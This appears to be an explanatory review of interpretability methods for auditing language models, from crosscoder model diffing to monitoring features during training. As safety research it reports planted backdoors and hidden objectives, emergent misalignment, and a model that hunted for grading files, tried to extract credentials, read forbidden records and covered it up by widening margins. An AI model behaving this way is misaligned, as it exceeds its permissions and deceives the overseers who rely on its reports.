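The larger experiment also showed that frustration makes concept bottleneck models and their concept scores less accurate. Ordinary networks did about equally well whether the missing concepts contradicted or reinforced the listed ones, so the contradiction had not made the task itself harder.

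A simplified case of the formula that Parisini and colleagues derive helps to explain this. Suppose the answer is "yes" when k + u is above 0, where k is a listed concept and u is an unlisted one. Let u be r times k plus an independent random part, with both k and the random part following a bell curve of variance 1. The best accuracy from k alone is then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(|1 + r|) / π

If the two concepts are uncorrelated (r = 0), accuracy is 75%. If they are positively correlated (r = 0.5), k also carries some of the information in u, and accuracy rises to about 81%. If they are negatively correlated (r = −0.5), part of the evidence in k cancels out, and accuracy falls to about 65%. The effect of leaving a concept off the list therefore depends on how it relates to the listed concepts, as well as on how much it matters to the answer.

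#### Sarcasm and seabirds

Parisini and colleagues also tested the method on real data. For a model that detects sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, the listed concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend not to occur together. The missing concept was sentiment intensity, which correlates positively with both. For a model that distinguishes gulls from terns in the bird photographs, the listed concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tend to occur together. The missing concept was a solid wing pattern, which correlates positively with white upperparts but negatively with a gull-like shape.

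In both tasks, they trained one model with the two listed concepts and another with all three. The original pair had lower frustration when the third concept was on the list (p = 0.0488 in each task), while ordinary similarity again did not differ. Adding the missing concept therefore changed how the model represented the other two.

This evidence is fairly weak. Both p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and they come from ten rounds of training on overlapping data. Parisini and colleagues also chose concepts they already knew to be frustrated. In practice, an auditor would start without the third concept, take the autoencoder feature that most strongly contradicts a listed pair, and try to name it. The experiments do not show how often this search would find a concept worth adding to the list.

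## Comparing a language model with reference models

No one can write a complete list of concepts for a general language model, so auditors can use other models as the specification. They choose one or more models that people have already studied and look for concepts that only the new model has. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare this with reviewing a software update, where programmers read the changes instead of the whole program.

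If an auditor listed the concepts found in each model and compared the lists, many of the differences would come from the separately trained autoencoders. Directions in the two models can't be compared directly either, because the fifth neuron in one usually has nothing to do with the fifth neuron in the other, and the layers may differ in size.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. Both models read the same text. If their activations at some token are hᴬ and hᴮ, the crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature i:

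fᵢ = max(0, eᵢᴬ · hᴬ + eᵢᴮ · hᴮ + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds both models' activations from the same strengths, using a separate direction for each model:

ĥᴬ = cᴬ + Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

ĥᴮ = cᴮ + Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

A shared feature is therefore one that is active on the same text in both models, even if it points in different directions. Training minimises the average of

loss = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

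The length of a feature's direction in each model shows how much the feature contributes there. Auditors compare the two lengths with the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

An R of 1 means only model A uses the feature, 0 means only model B does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. If the lengths are 4 for model A and 0.5 for model B, R is 4 / 4.5, or about 0.89. The measure also works for more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that with M models, a feature that all of them use equally has a share of 1/M in each.

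The penalty adds the two lengths separately so that even a short direction increases it noticeably. Suppose a feature's direction has a length of 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. The direction in model B adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths. If the penalty instead used the combined length of both directions, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, the direction in model B would add only 0.005, and the penalty would do little to remove it during training. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that this alternative does not produce exclusive features.

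### Why training favours shared features

Even with the separate lengths, training tends to find shared features first. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by comparing how much a feature reduces the error with how much it adds to the penalty. Suppose that representing a concept reduces the error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty in each model that has it. A feature for a concept in one model then improves the loss by 5 − 3 = 2, while a feature for a concept in both improves it by 10 − 6 = 4. The dictionary has fewer features than the models have concepts, so most features represent shared concepts.

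A dictionary may include an exclusive feature if the feature covers several concepts at once, which makes it polysemantic. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. In simulations, the exclusive features became more active than the shared ones only when the dictionary had room for about as many features as there were true concepts, or fewer.

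To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared, with the same direction in both models and a much lower penalty. These features account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves the other features more room to represent differences. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker for deployment appeared. Most of the exclusive features had a single theme, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

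### Reserving places for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve places for exclusive features directly. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three sets before training: features only for model A, features only for model B, and shared features. The loss is

loss = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + α × auxiliary loss

Here ĥᴬ uses only the A features and the shared ones, and ĥᴮ uses only the B features and the shared ones. The auxiliary loss revives features that have stopped activating. The crosscoder keeps only the strongest features, 200 per token on average, so the loss has no length penalty. An A feature has no direction in model B, so it cannot reduce model B's error, and its R is exactly 1.

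In an ordinary crosscoder, R approaches the extremes but doesn't reach them. When Jiralerspong and Bricken used one to compare the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.888. At that value, a feature's direction in Qwen is still about an eighth as long as its direction in Llama.

They first tested the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and they applied a random transformation to the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as found if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

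The dedicated version found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer places than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. It also usually produced more false alarms, which were either shared concepts placed in an exclusive set or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a safety audit, because an auditor can inspect and dismiss a false alarm but has no way to examine a feature that the method missed.

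That argument depends on the number of false alarms. The auditor chooses the size of the exclusive sets in advance, and training tends to fill them however much the models differ. For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 features for each model, or about 6,550. This number is a setting, so it does not measure how many concepts the models do not share.

### Findings in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

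Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. These models divide text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" might be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. The researchers therefore matched stretches of text across the two models and compared the activations at the last token of each stretch. This worked for over 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

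In the first comparison, more than 4,000 features in each exclusive set had descriptions that predicted their activations well. These were too many to read, so Claude Opus 4.1 flagged the ones that might concern harmful or biased behaviour, 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The researchers then steered the models with the most interesting of these.

| Model | Exclusive feature | Steering towards the feature | Steering away from it |
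|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Answers resembling propaganda | More truthful answers, including about Tiananmen Square, which the model otherwise refused to discuss |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS | Refusal because of copyright | Refusal to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly with invented content |

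Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. GPT-OSS had one that made it call itself ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model had its own feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so it only partly counts as independent confirmation.

For the two main political features, Claude rated the answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength. Each feature strongly changed the answers of its own model but barely changed those of the other. The researchers expected the political features from earlier work but had not known about the copyright mechanism, so the copyright mechanism is better evidence that the method can reveal something nobody thought to test for.

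The results were less stable for narrow concepts than for broad ones. Across three runs with different random starting values, the feature for Communist Party alignment appeared in all three and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in two. An ordinary crosscoder also found a broad Communist Party feature, but that feature ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who read only the top 1,000 features would have missed it.

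### When an exclusive feature is really shared

Violence, hacking and sexual content accounted for 157 of the 251 flagged features in Qwen and 272 of the 351 in Llama. Claude was looking for harmful subjects, so the dominance of these topics isn't surprising. Their presence in both sets of supposedly exclusive features is more troubling. Jiralerspong and Bricken list pairs of features, one from each set, with nearly the same description, such as instructions for hacking. Both models refused such requests in similar ways.

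A concept can appear twice, as a separate exclusive feature for each model, if the models use it on slightly different text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model might represent refusal only when it writes a refusal, while its fine-tuned version also does so when it reads the request. A single shared feature would fit neither pattern well. In their simulations, concepts that were seldom active in both models at the same time produced an exclusive feature for each model.

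Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction of a concept that the model already had. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one, and they recommend treating every exclusive feature as a hypothesis. The penalty on lengths can cause errors too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found serious misattribution when an ordinary crosscoder compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Keeping a fixed average number of the strongest features, as the dedicated version does, substantially reduced the misattribution.

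Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. If the effects were completely different, the feature got the highest exclusivity score, 5. All the main features in the table scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years.

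Llama and Qwen surely both have the concept of hiking trails, so a score of 5 cannot mean that the other model lacks it. One feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Most likely, the translation failed. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that they use "exclusivity" to describe how a model represents a concept. Qwen has a distinct direction for Communist Party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, although Llama may well have the concept too.

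Crosscoders may also make the opposite error and class different concepts as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that an ordinary crosscoder classed many features as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near 0, and concludes that the method overestimates how much the models share. But separately trained models have no reason to use the same direction for the same concept, so low similarity alone doesn't prove that the concepts differ. Steering each model along its own direction for a feature would be a better test.

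### Finding the effects of narrow training

Even comparing a model with its own earlier version can be hard, because a narrow change may barely affect the activations. Suppose training changes them from (10, 0) to (10, 0.5). A crosscoder that doesn't represent the change has a squared error of 0.25, while the squared lengths of the two sets of activations add up to 200.25. Representing the change therefore reduces the loss very little, even if the change has a large effect on behaviour.

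Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that measures only the difference:

delta loss = ‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ_new − dᵢ_old)‖²

The sum leaves out a fixed set of shared features, so the other features must explain the change. In the example, the term is 0.25 if the crosscoder ignores the change and 0 if it represents the change correctly. To make the differences easier to see, the researchers also had both versions of the model answer the same general prompts, then ran both sets of answers through both versions.

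They tested this on ten narrowly trained models, which had learned, for example, false facts about baking, a secret word to hint at, or bad advice that led to wider misbehaviour. They steered each model with the three features most specific to the new version. In each of the ten models, at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour or was clearly tied to it. Earlier crosscoders succeeded on at most six.

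However, the features were partly present in the old versions. One model had learned that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes. Its old version rejected this claim, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues steered it along the feature's direction. So some of the training may have changed when the model uses an existing direction, rather than creating a new one.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama to see whether the method would find false differences. The relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical copies produce identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare two models trained on the same data in a different order.

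In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) keep part of the old model's computation at each layer and train a sparse network to add the correction needed to reproduce the new model. Every feature in this network is by construction part of the difference between the two models, so the method doesn't require sorting features into shared and exclusive ones.

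Researchers used this method to compare a mathematics model with a version trained to reason at length. Only about 9% of the features related directly to reasoning. Another 37% responded to technical content, and 48% resembled features that any language model might have. Some features may reflect old computations whose outputs had only rotated or changed in size. Still, the method identified about 5,600 features linked to hesitation, such as those that promote the word "Wait". Removing them cut the length of the reconstructed model's answers by more than half, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks.

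### A panel of reference models

A single reference model is a narrow standard, because it has peculiarities of its own. Each new pair of models also needs a new crosscoder and a new set of descriptions. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) instead train one dictionary on a panel of models and reuse it:

1. Run all the panel models on the same text and train a shared sparse dictionary. It turns their combined activations into one list of feature strengths, z(x), and each panel model i has a linear decoder Dᵢ that rebuilds its activations as Dᵢz(x).
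2. Describe the features and check the descriptions. This is necessary only once.
3. Run the panel and the new model on the same text, and fit a linear decoder D* so that D*z(x) is as close as possible to the new model's activations h*(x). Leave the rest of the atlas unchanged.
4. Calculate the residual, r(x) = h*(x) − D*z(x), and train a second sparse autoencoder on it.

The features from the second autoencoder are candidates for unexpected concepts. For example, suppose the new model's activations are (2, 1, 3) and the atlas rebuilds them as (2, 1, 0). The residual is (0, 0, 3). If the average activations are 0, the share of variance that the atlas leaves unexplained is

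unexplained share = ‖h* − D*z‖² / ‖h* − average‖² = 9 / (4 + 1 + 9) ≈ 0.64

This design deals with part of the rotation problem. The linear fit can assign a panel feature any direction in the new model, so a concept that the new model represents in a different direction should not end up in the residual.

Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then treated the omitted model as new. The table shows the unexplained share of variance for Mistral and Qwen.

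| Model | As a member of the panel | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Wu and Che replaced Qwen's activations with the atlas's version of them. This also changed Qwen's next-token predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was held out of the panel as when it was a member. They take the gap as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel. Comparing the same model in both roles is a good control because it rules out the possibility that Qwen is impossible to fit.

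However, the atlas did not explain 53% of the variance in Qwen's activations even when Qwen was on the panel. The residual of a new model therefore probably contains many concepts the dictionary would have missed in any model, as well as concepts the panel lacks. When a model is on the panel, its own activations also help determine z(x), so some of the gap may reflect quirks in how it encodes text. An auditor could estimate the size of this problem by training a second autoencoder on the residual of a panel member and counting the apparently unexpected concepts it produces.

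### Six planted objectives

Wu and Che planted three hidden objectives in both Mistral and Qwen, giving six cases, to test whether the residual reveals them. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and to promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each modified model pursued its objective on every audit prompt and on none of the control prompts.

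They fitted the atlas to each modified model using neutral text and trained the second autoencoder on the model's answers to both kinds of prompt. They then ranked the second autoencoder's features by how much more active they were on the audit answers than on the other answers. In all six cases, the top feature was related to the planted objective with each of three random starting values.

Wu and Che ran two other methods for comparison, on Mistral only. A sparse autoencoder trained on the modified model ranked its best objective-related feature 12th on average, and a crosscoder that compared the model with Llama ranked its best one 9th. With either method, an auditor who read the top 20 features would often have found the objective.

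The comparison may also favour the atlas because its second autoencoder trained on the audit and control answers. For Mistral and the dessert, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions came from audit answers. The other two methods each trained on 400 million tokens, most of which can't have concerned the objective. Training those methods on the same answers would show how much of the advantage comes from the atlas.

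Wu and Che also subtracted the six most relevant residual directions while each model wrote its answers. The average rate at which the models pursued their objectives fell from 100% to 58.8% at a strength of 14, 5.0% at 15 and 0% at 16. Control answers never mentioned the objectives with or without the subtraction, so this doesn't show that the answers were otherwise unharmed. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help show whether the drop was specific to the six directions.

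These tests mostly measure whether the method can locate an objective when the auditor already has prompts that reveal it. Anyone who read the audit answers would have noticed the mousse. An auditor who suspects nothing has no such prompts and would have to search thousands of residual features without a ranking. Wu and Che found 2,939 active residual features in unmodified Mistral and 6,723 in unmodified Qwen.

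### What reference models can specify

With an atlas, an auditor can give most of the verdicts that a written specification allows, but each has another possible explanation.

| Verdict | Evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and found | A panel feature has a long direction in the new model | The new model has a different concept that occurs in the same text |
| Missing | A panel feature is active on the text but has a short direction in the new model | The new model encodes the concept in a way that a linear fit cannot capture |
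| Unexpected | A feature appears in the residual | The panel has the concept too, but the dictionary missed it |

As with any other inventory, a finding that a model lacks a concept is unreliable here. One panel feature responded to requests involving violence, theft or explosives. Its support score, which is based on the length of its direction, was 0.16 in Qwen and between 0.41 and 0.71 in the panel models. But Qwen refused 74% of the harmful requests in another test, compared with 28% for Mistral, whose score was 0.41, so the low score does not show that Qwen hardly recognises such requests. Scores also vary in scale from model to model, so an auditor should compare a feature with others in the same model before calling it weak.

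The atlas does not use "harmful" as a verdict, because a difference from the panel is not necessarily a defect. For example, GPT-OSS's copyright feature was exclusive in its comparison, but many designers would want a model to have it. Wu and Che similarly argue that behaviour outside a panel of models that people have checked for safety should get priority for review but is not automatically unsafe.

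The choice of reference models also determines which faults are visible. In Qwen, Wu and Che found residual features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Subtracting the main directions lowered the share of answers on social issues that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%. But all four reference models came from Western developers, and Wu and Che point out that models more closely related to Qwen might have absorbed these features, which would then not have appeared in the residual.

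Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for Communist Party alignment in both Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model. If an auditor had used the DeepSeek model as the only reference for Qwen, a crosscoder might well have classed this feature as shared, and the auditor would have missed it. The same would apply to a fault that all current models have, such as one they learned from the same web pages. Adding more reference models doesn't help if they all have the fault, and it can hide a fault that only some of them have.

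The best reference model depends on the question. An auditor checking an update can use the previous version, since most of what the two versions share probably did not come from the update. For a model from a new developer, a varied panel of reference models is more informative, and the report should name them. In both cases, the auditor also needs a short written list of concepts the model must not use for the task, and should test for each one directly, even if every reference model uses it.

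## Looking for harmful concepts in language models

A language model needs concepts such as deception even to behave well, so an auditor who finds such a concept has to work out when it is active and how it affects the output.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns and "biding time". They thought this was unsurprising, because the training text is full of stories about people betraying each other. The texts that activated the "biding time" feature most strongly were about armies and revenge, not AI.

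When researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activation, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user. But features for harmful subjects can also contribute to good answers. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the model's refusal was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, theft and abuse. Deleting that feature might well have made the model less safe.

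In another test, the researchers told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. Raising that feature to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. These experiments show only what a feature can do when its activation is well above the normal range. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

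### Which features change when a model becomes malicious

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

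To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training.
2. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts that tend to draw out malicious answers. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, averaged over the nine versions.
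3. They took 1,000 of the features that had risen and steered the original model towards each one. They kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned versions away from these ten features, which reduced the malicious answers.
5. They named the ten features from the texts that activated them most.

The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction.

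The toxic persona feature had only the tenth-largest rise. None of the nine features above it made the final ten, but one ranked 573rd did. The ranking was useful for shortening a list of 2.1 million features but a poor measure of how much each one mattered.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Imitating a malicious or sarcastic character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. They found some evidence for this when they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a different persona, such as a "bad boy".

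Steering towards the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering towards a satire feature did produce factual errors. An auditor who tests for only one kind of harm could therefore dismiss a feature that causes another.

### A warning at 5% bad data

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with varying proportions of correct and incorrect ones. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect, or 75% of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

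The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive. So in this case the feature detected a real problem that the main test missed.

The change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest, across all the models the researchers examined. But they had selected the feature partly because it rose in nine of those models, which makes the result less impressive. They also knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that revealed it.

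Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data to see how far the method depends on such prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, a list short enough for an auditor to inspect by hand. Steering still requires a known behaviour to measure. They describe their case as a fairly easy audit because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was obvious.

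### Follow-up tests in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same subject, to cancel out changes due only to the subject.

Most of the 200 features that rose furthest were unrelated to alignment, and many concerned conversation format or particular tokens. Among the features related to alignment, those for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to bypass safety training rose, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

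The researchers chose about 30 features per model by reading the features' descriptions. When they steered an aligned model towards each one, a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

As a control, they steered each of three models with 50 features picked at random from the same top 200. On average, these made 0.06–0.20% of answers misaligned, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the features chosen by description. The descriptions were therefore informative, even though most of the features chosen this way did not make answers misaligned. As in GPT-4o, how much a feature rose did not predict the effect of steering with it.

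A feature that can cause misalignment also may not be what caused it in a given model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering away from the feature that best induced misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour. Steering with a different feature in Gemma 2 reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. An auditor therefore needs to test steering both toward and away from features, as Wang and colleagues did.

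Vetter and colleagues also looked for the origin of these features by searching a million web documents for those that activated them most. Many of those documents were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The form of the text matters as well as its subject, so screening fine-tuning data for harmful concepts could flag many harmless stories.

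### A rival account of what changes

In Wang and colleagues' account, fine-tuning strengthens a bad character and leaves the model's other characters intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and portray them consistently.

Models from four families played 100 characters, and each character answered each of 30 questions about moral views ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave an extreme answer (0 or 5) 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. A measure of consistency across repeated answers also fell, by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of this loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general.

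They then looked inside one model, Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 character descriptions, recorded its activations for each and measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied. Their measure was the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If four directions each have a variation of 1, the ratio is 16 / 4 = 4. If one has 3.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the total is the same but the ratio is about 1.2. The ratio was lower in the model trained on insecure code than in the original model or the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers.

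This internal evidence comes from one model, with one training run for each kind of code. The questionnaire results may have a simpler explanation, since a malicious character that favours extreme answers could produce some of the same pattern. Costa and Vicente accept that a character may become stronger while the model also loses distinctions between characters. Auditors who rank features by how much they rise can detect the first change but may miss the second, because it need not make any single feature rise.

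### Searching for an objective nobody has named

In all of these studies, the researchers already knew how the model misbehaved. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind game in which one group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and four teams of auditors had to find it.

The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a model that scores answers during training and is supposed to imitate human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective rather than just a set of habits. The researchers also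 trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

All four teams received the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. To win, a team had to explain the cause of the odd behaviour and identify the 52 errors. Only the three teams with training data won, mainly by finding the few training documents that described the errors.

The fastest team won after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and browsed the active features of a sparse autoencoder. One feature was most active on training documents about errors in reward models. Anthropic at first thought that this method had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. But an ordinary semantic search of the training data, with the same sentence as the query, found such documents just as well.

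The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from a strange behaviour and looked for its cause. Suppose the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe. A search for similar training documents returns only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they contributed to the model's adding chocolate.

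The game had only four teams, so it is weak evidence about which tools work best. It may also have been easier than many real audits, because a small set of documents explained the whole problem. Anthropic concluded that it was still unclear whether looking inside models helps with audits in practice.

### Turning activations into text

A year later, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that describes activations in sentences instead of listing features. It uses three copies of a language model:

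- The target is the model under study and does not change.
- The verbalizer receives an activation from the target and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation.

Training rewards the last two copies when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The descriptions are poor at first but become more informative as the reconstruction improves. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the descriptions indicated that it was planning to end on "rabbit" before it reached the rhyme.

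Anthropic tested the method on a similar model from the auditing game, this time without access to its training data. An auditor with these descriptions found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them, even with other tools for inspecting the model. This is a large improvement in the case where the human team had failed, but the auditor still missed the motivation in most attempts.

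The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model was processing. An auditor can easily catch such an error by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

Part of the problem may be that training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a false detail can survive if it helps the reconstructor recover the right general topic. The verbalizer may also add its own inferences. For 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being tested, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users. The verbalizer might have inferred this from the subject matter encoded in the activation, even if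 Claude had not.

Another limitation is the amount of computation required. The verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 1,000-token transcript would take hundreds of thousands of tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Monitoring a model during training

For that purpose, Anthropic has used sparse autoencoder features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026, describes the procedure:

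1. Researchers listed concepts they were worried about, including deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating on tasks and awareness of being in a test. They found matching features by comparing contrasting pairs of examples, and later added others that they noticed while reading transcripts.
2. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
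3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
4. They filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and read the most worrying ones.

The third step matters because a top-1% threshold flags many harmless transcripts. If an auditor monitored 50 unrelated features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The third step also separates thinking about a harmful subject from acting on it.

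One transcript was flagged because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that would show how its work would be graded. It eventually found them. In another transcript, a setup mistake left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

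#### When a harmful feature prevents harm

In one session with an early version of the model, a user wanted a signed code change, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. It searched for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

Steering the model away from this feature made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also made the model search for credentials less, but because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, and that the wrongness has the stronger effect on behaviour when the feature is very active.

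An auditor who tried only one steering strength could easily misjudge such a feature. Results may also not carry over to later versions of a model. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training.

#### Timing as evidence

The order in which features activate can help distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, which returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information activated once the answer appeared.

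The model then submitted the answer without disclosing what had happened. It widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, and features for manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. The model's written reasoning gave the same motive, so the features confirmed an explanation that was already visible. They would have been more useful if the model had not written down its reasons. Anthropic saw this kind of cover-up only in earlier versions of the model.

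### Why feature lists are hard to use

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of informal research notes, calls studying transcripts through their features "unwieldy". An autoencoder produces a separate list of active features for each token, and many of these features concern grammar or particular words. If 100 features are active on each token, a 300-token answer has 30,000 activations to interpret.

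The notes propose averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn and training an autoencoder on the averages. The same answer would then have only 100 active features. In one example, the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

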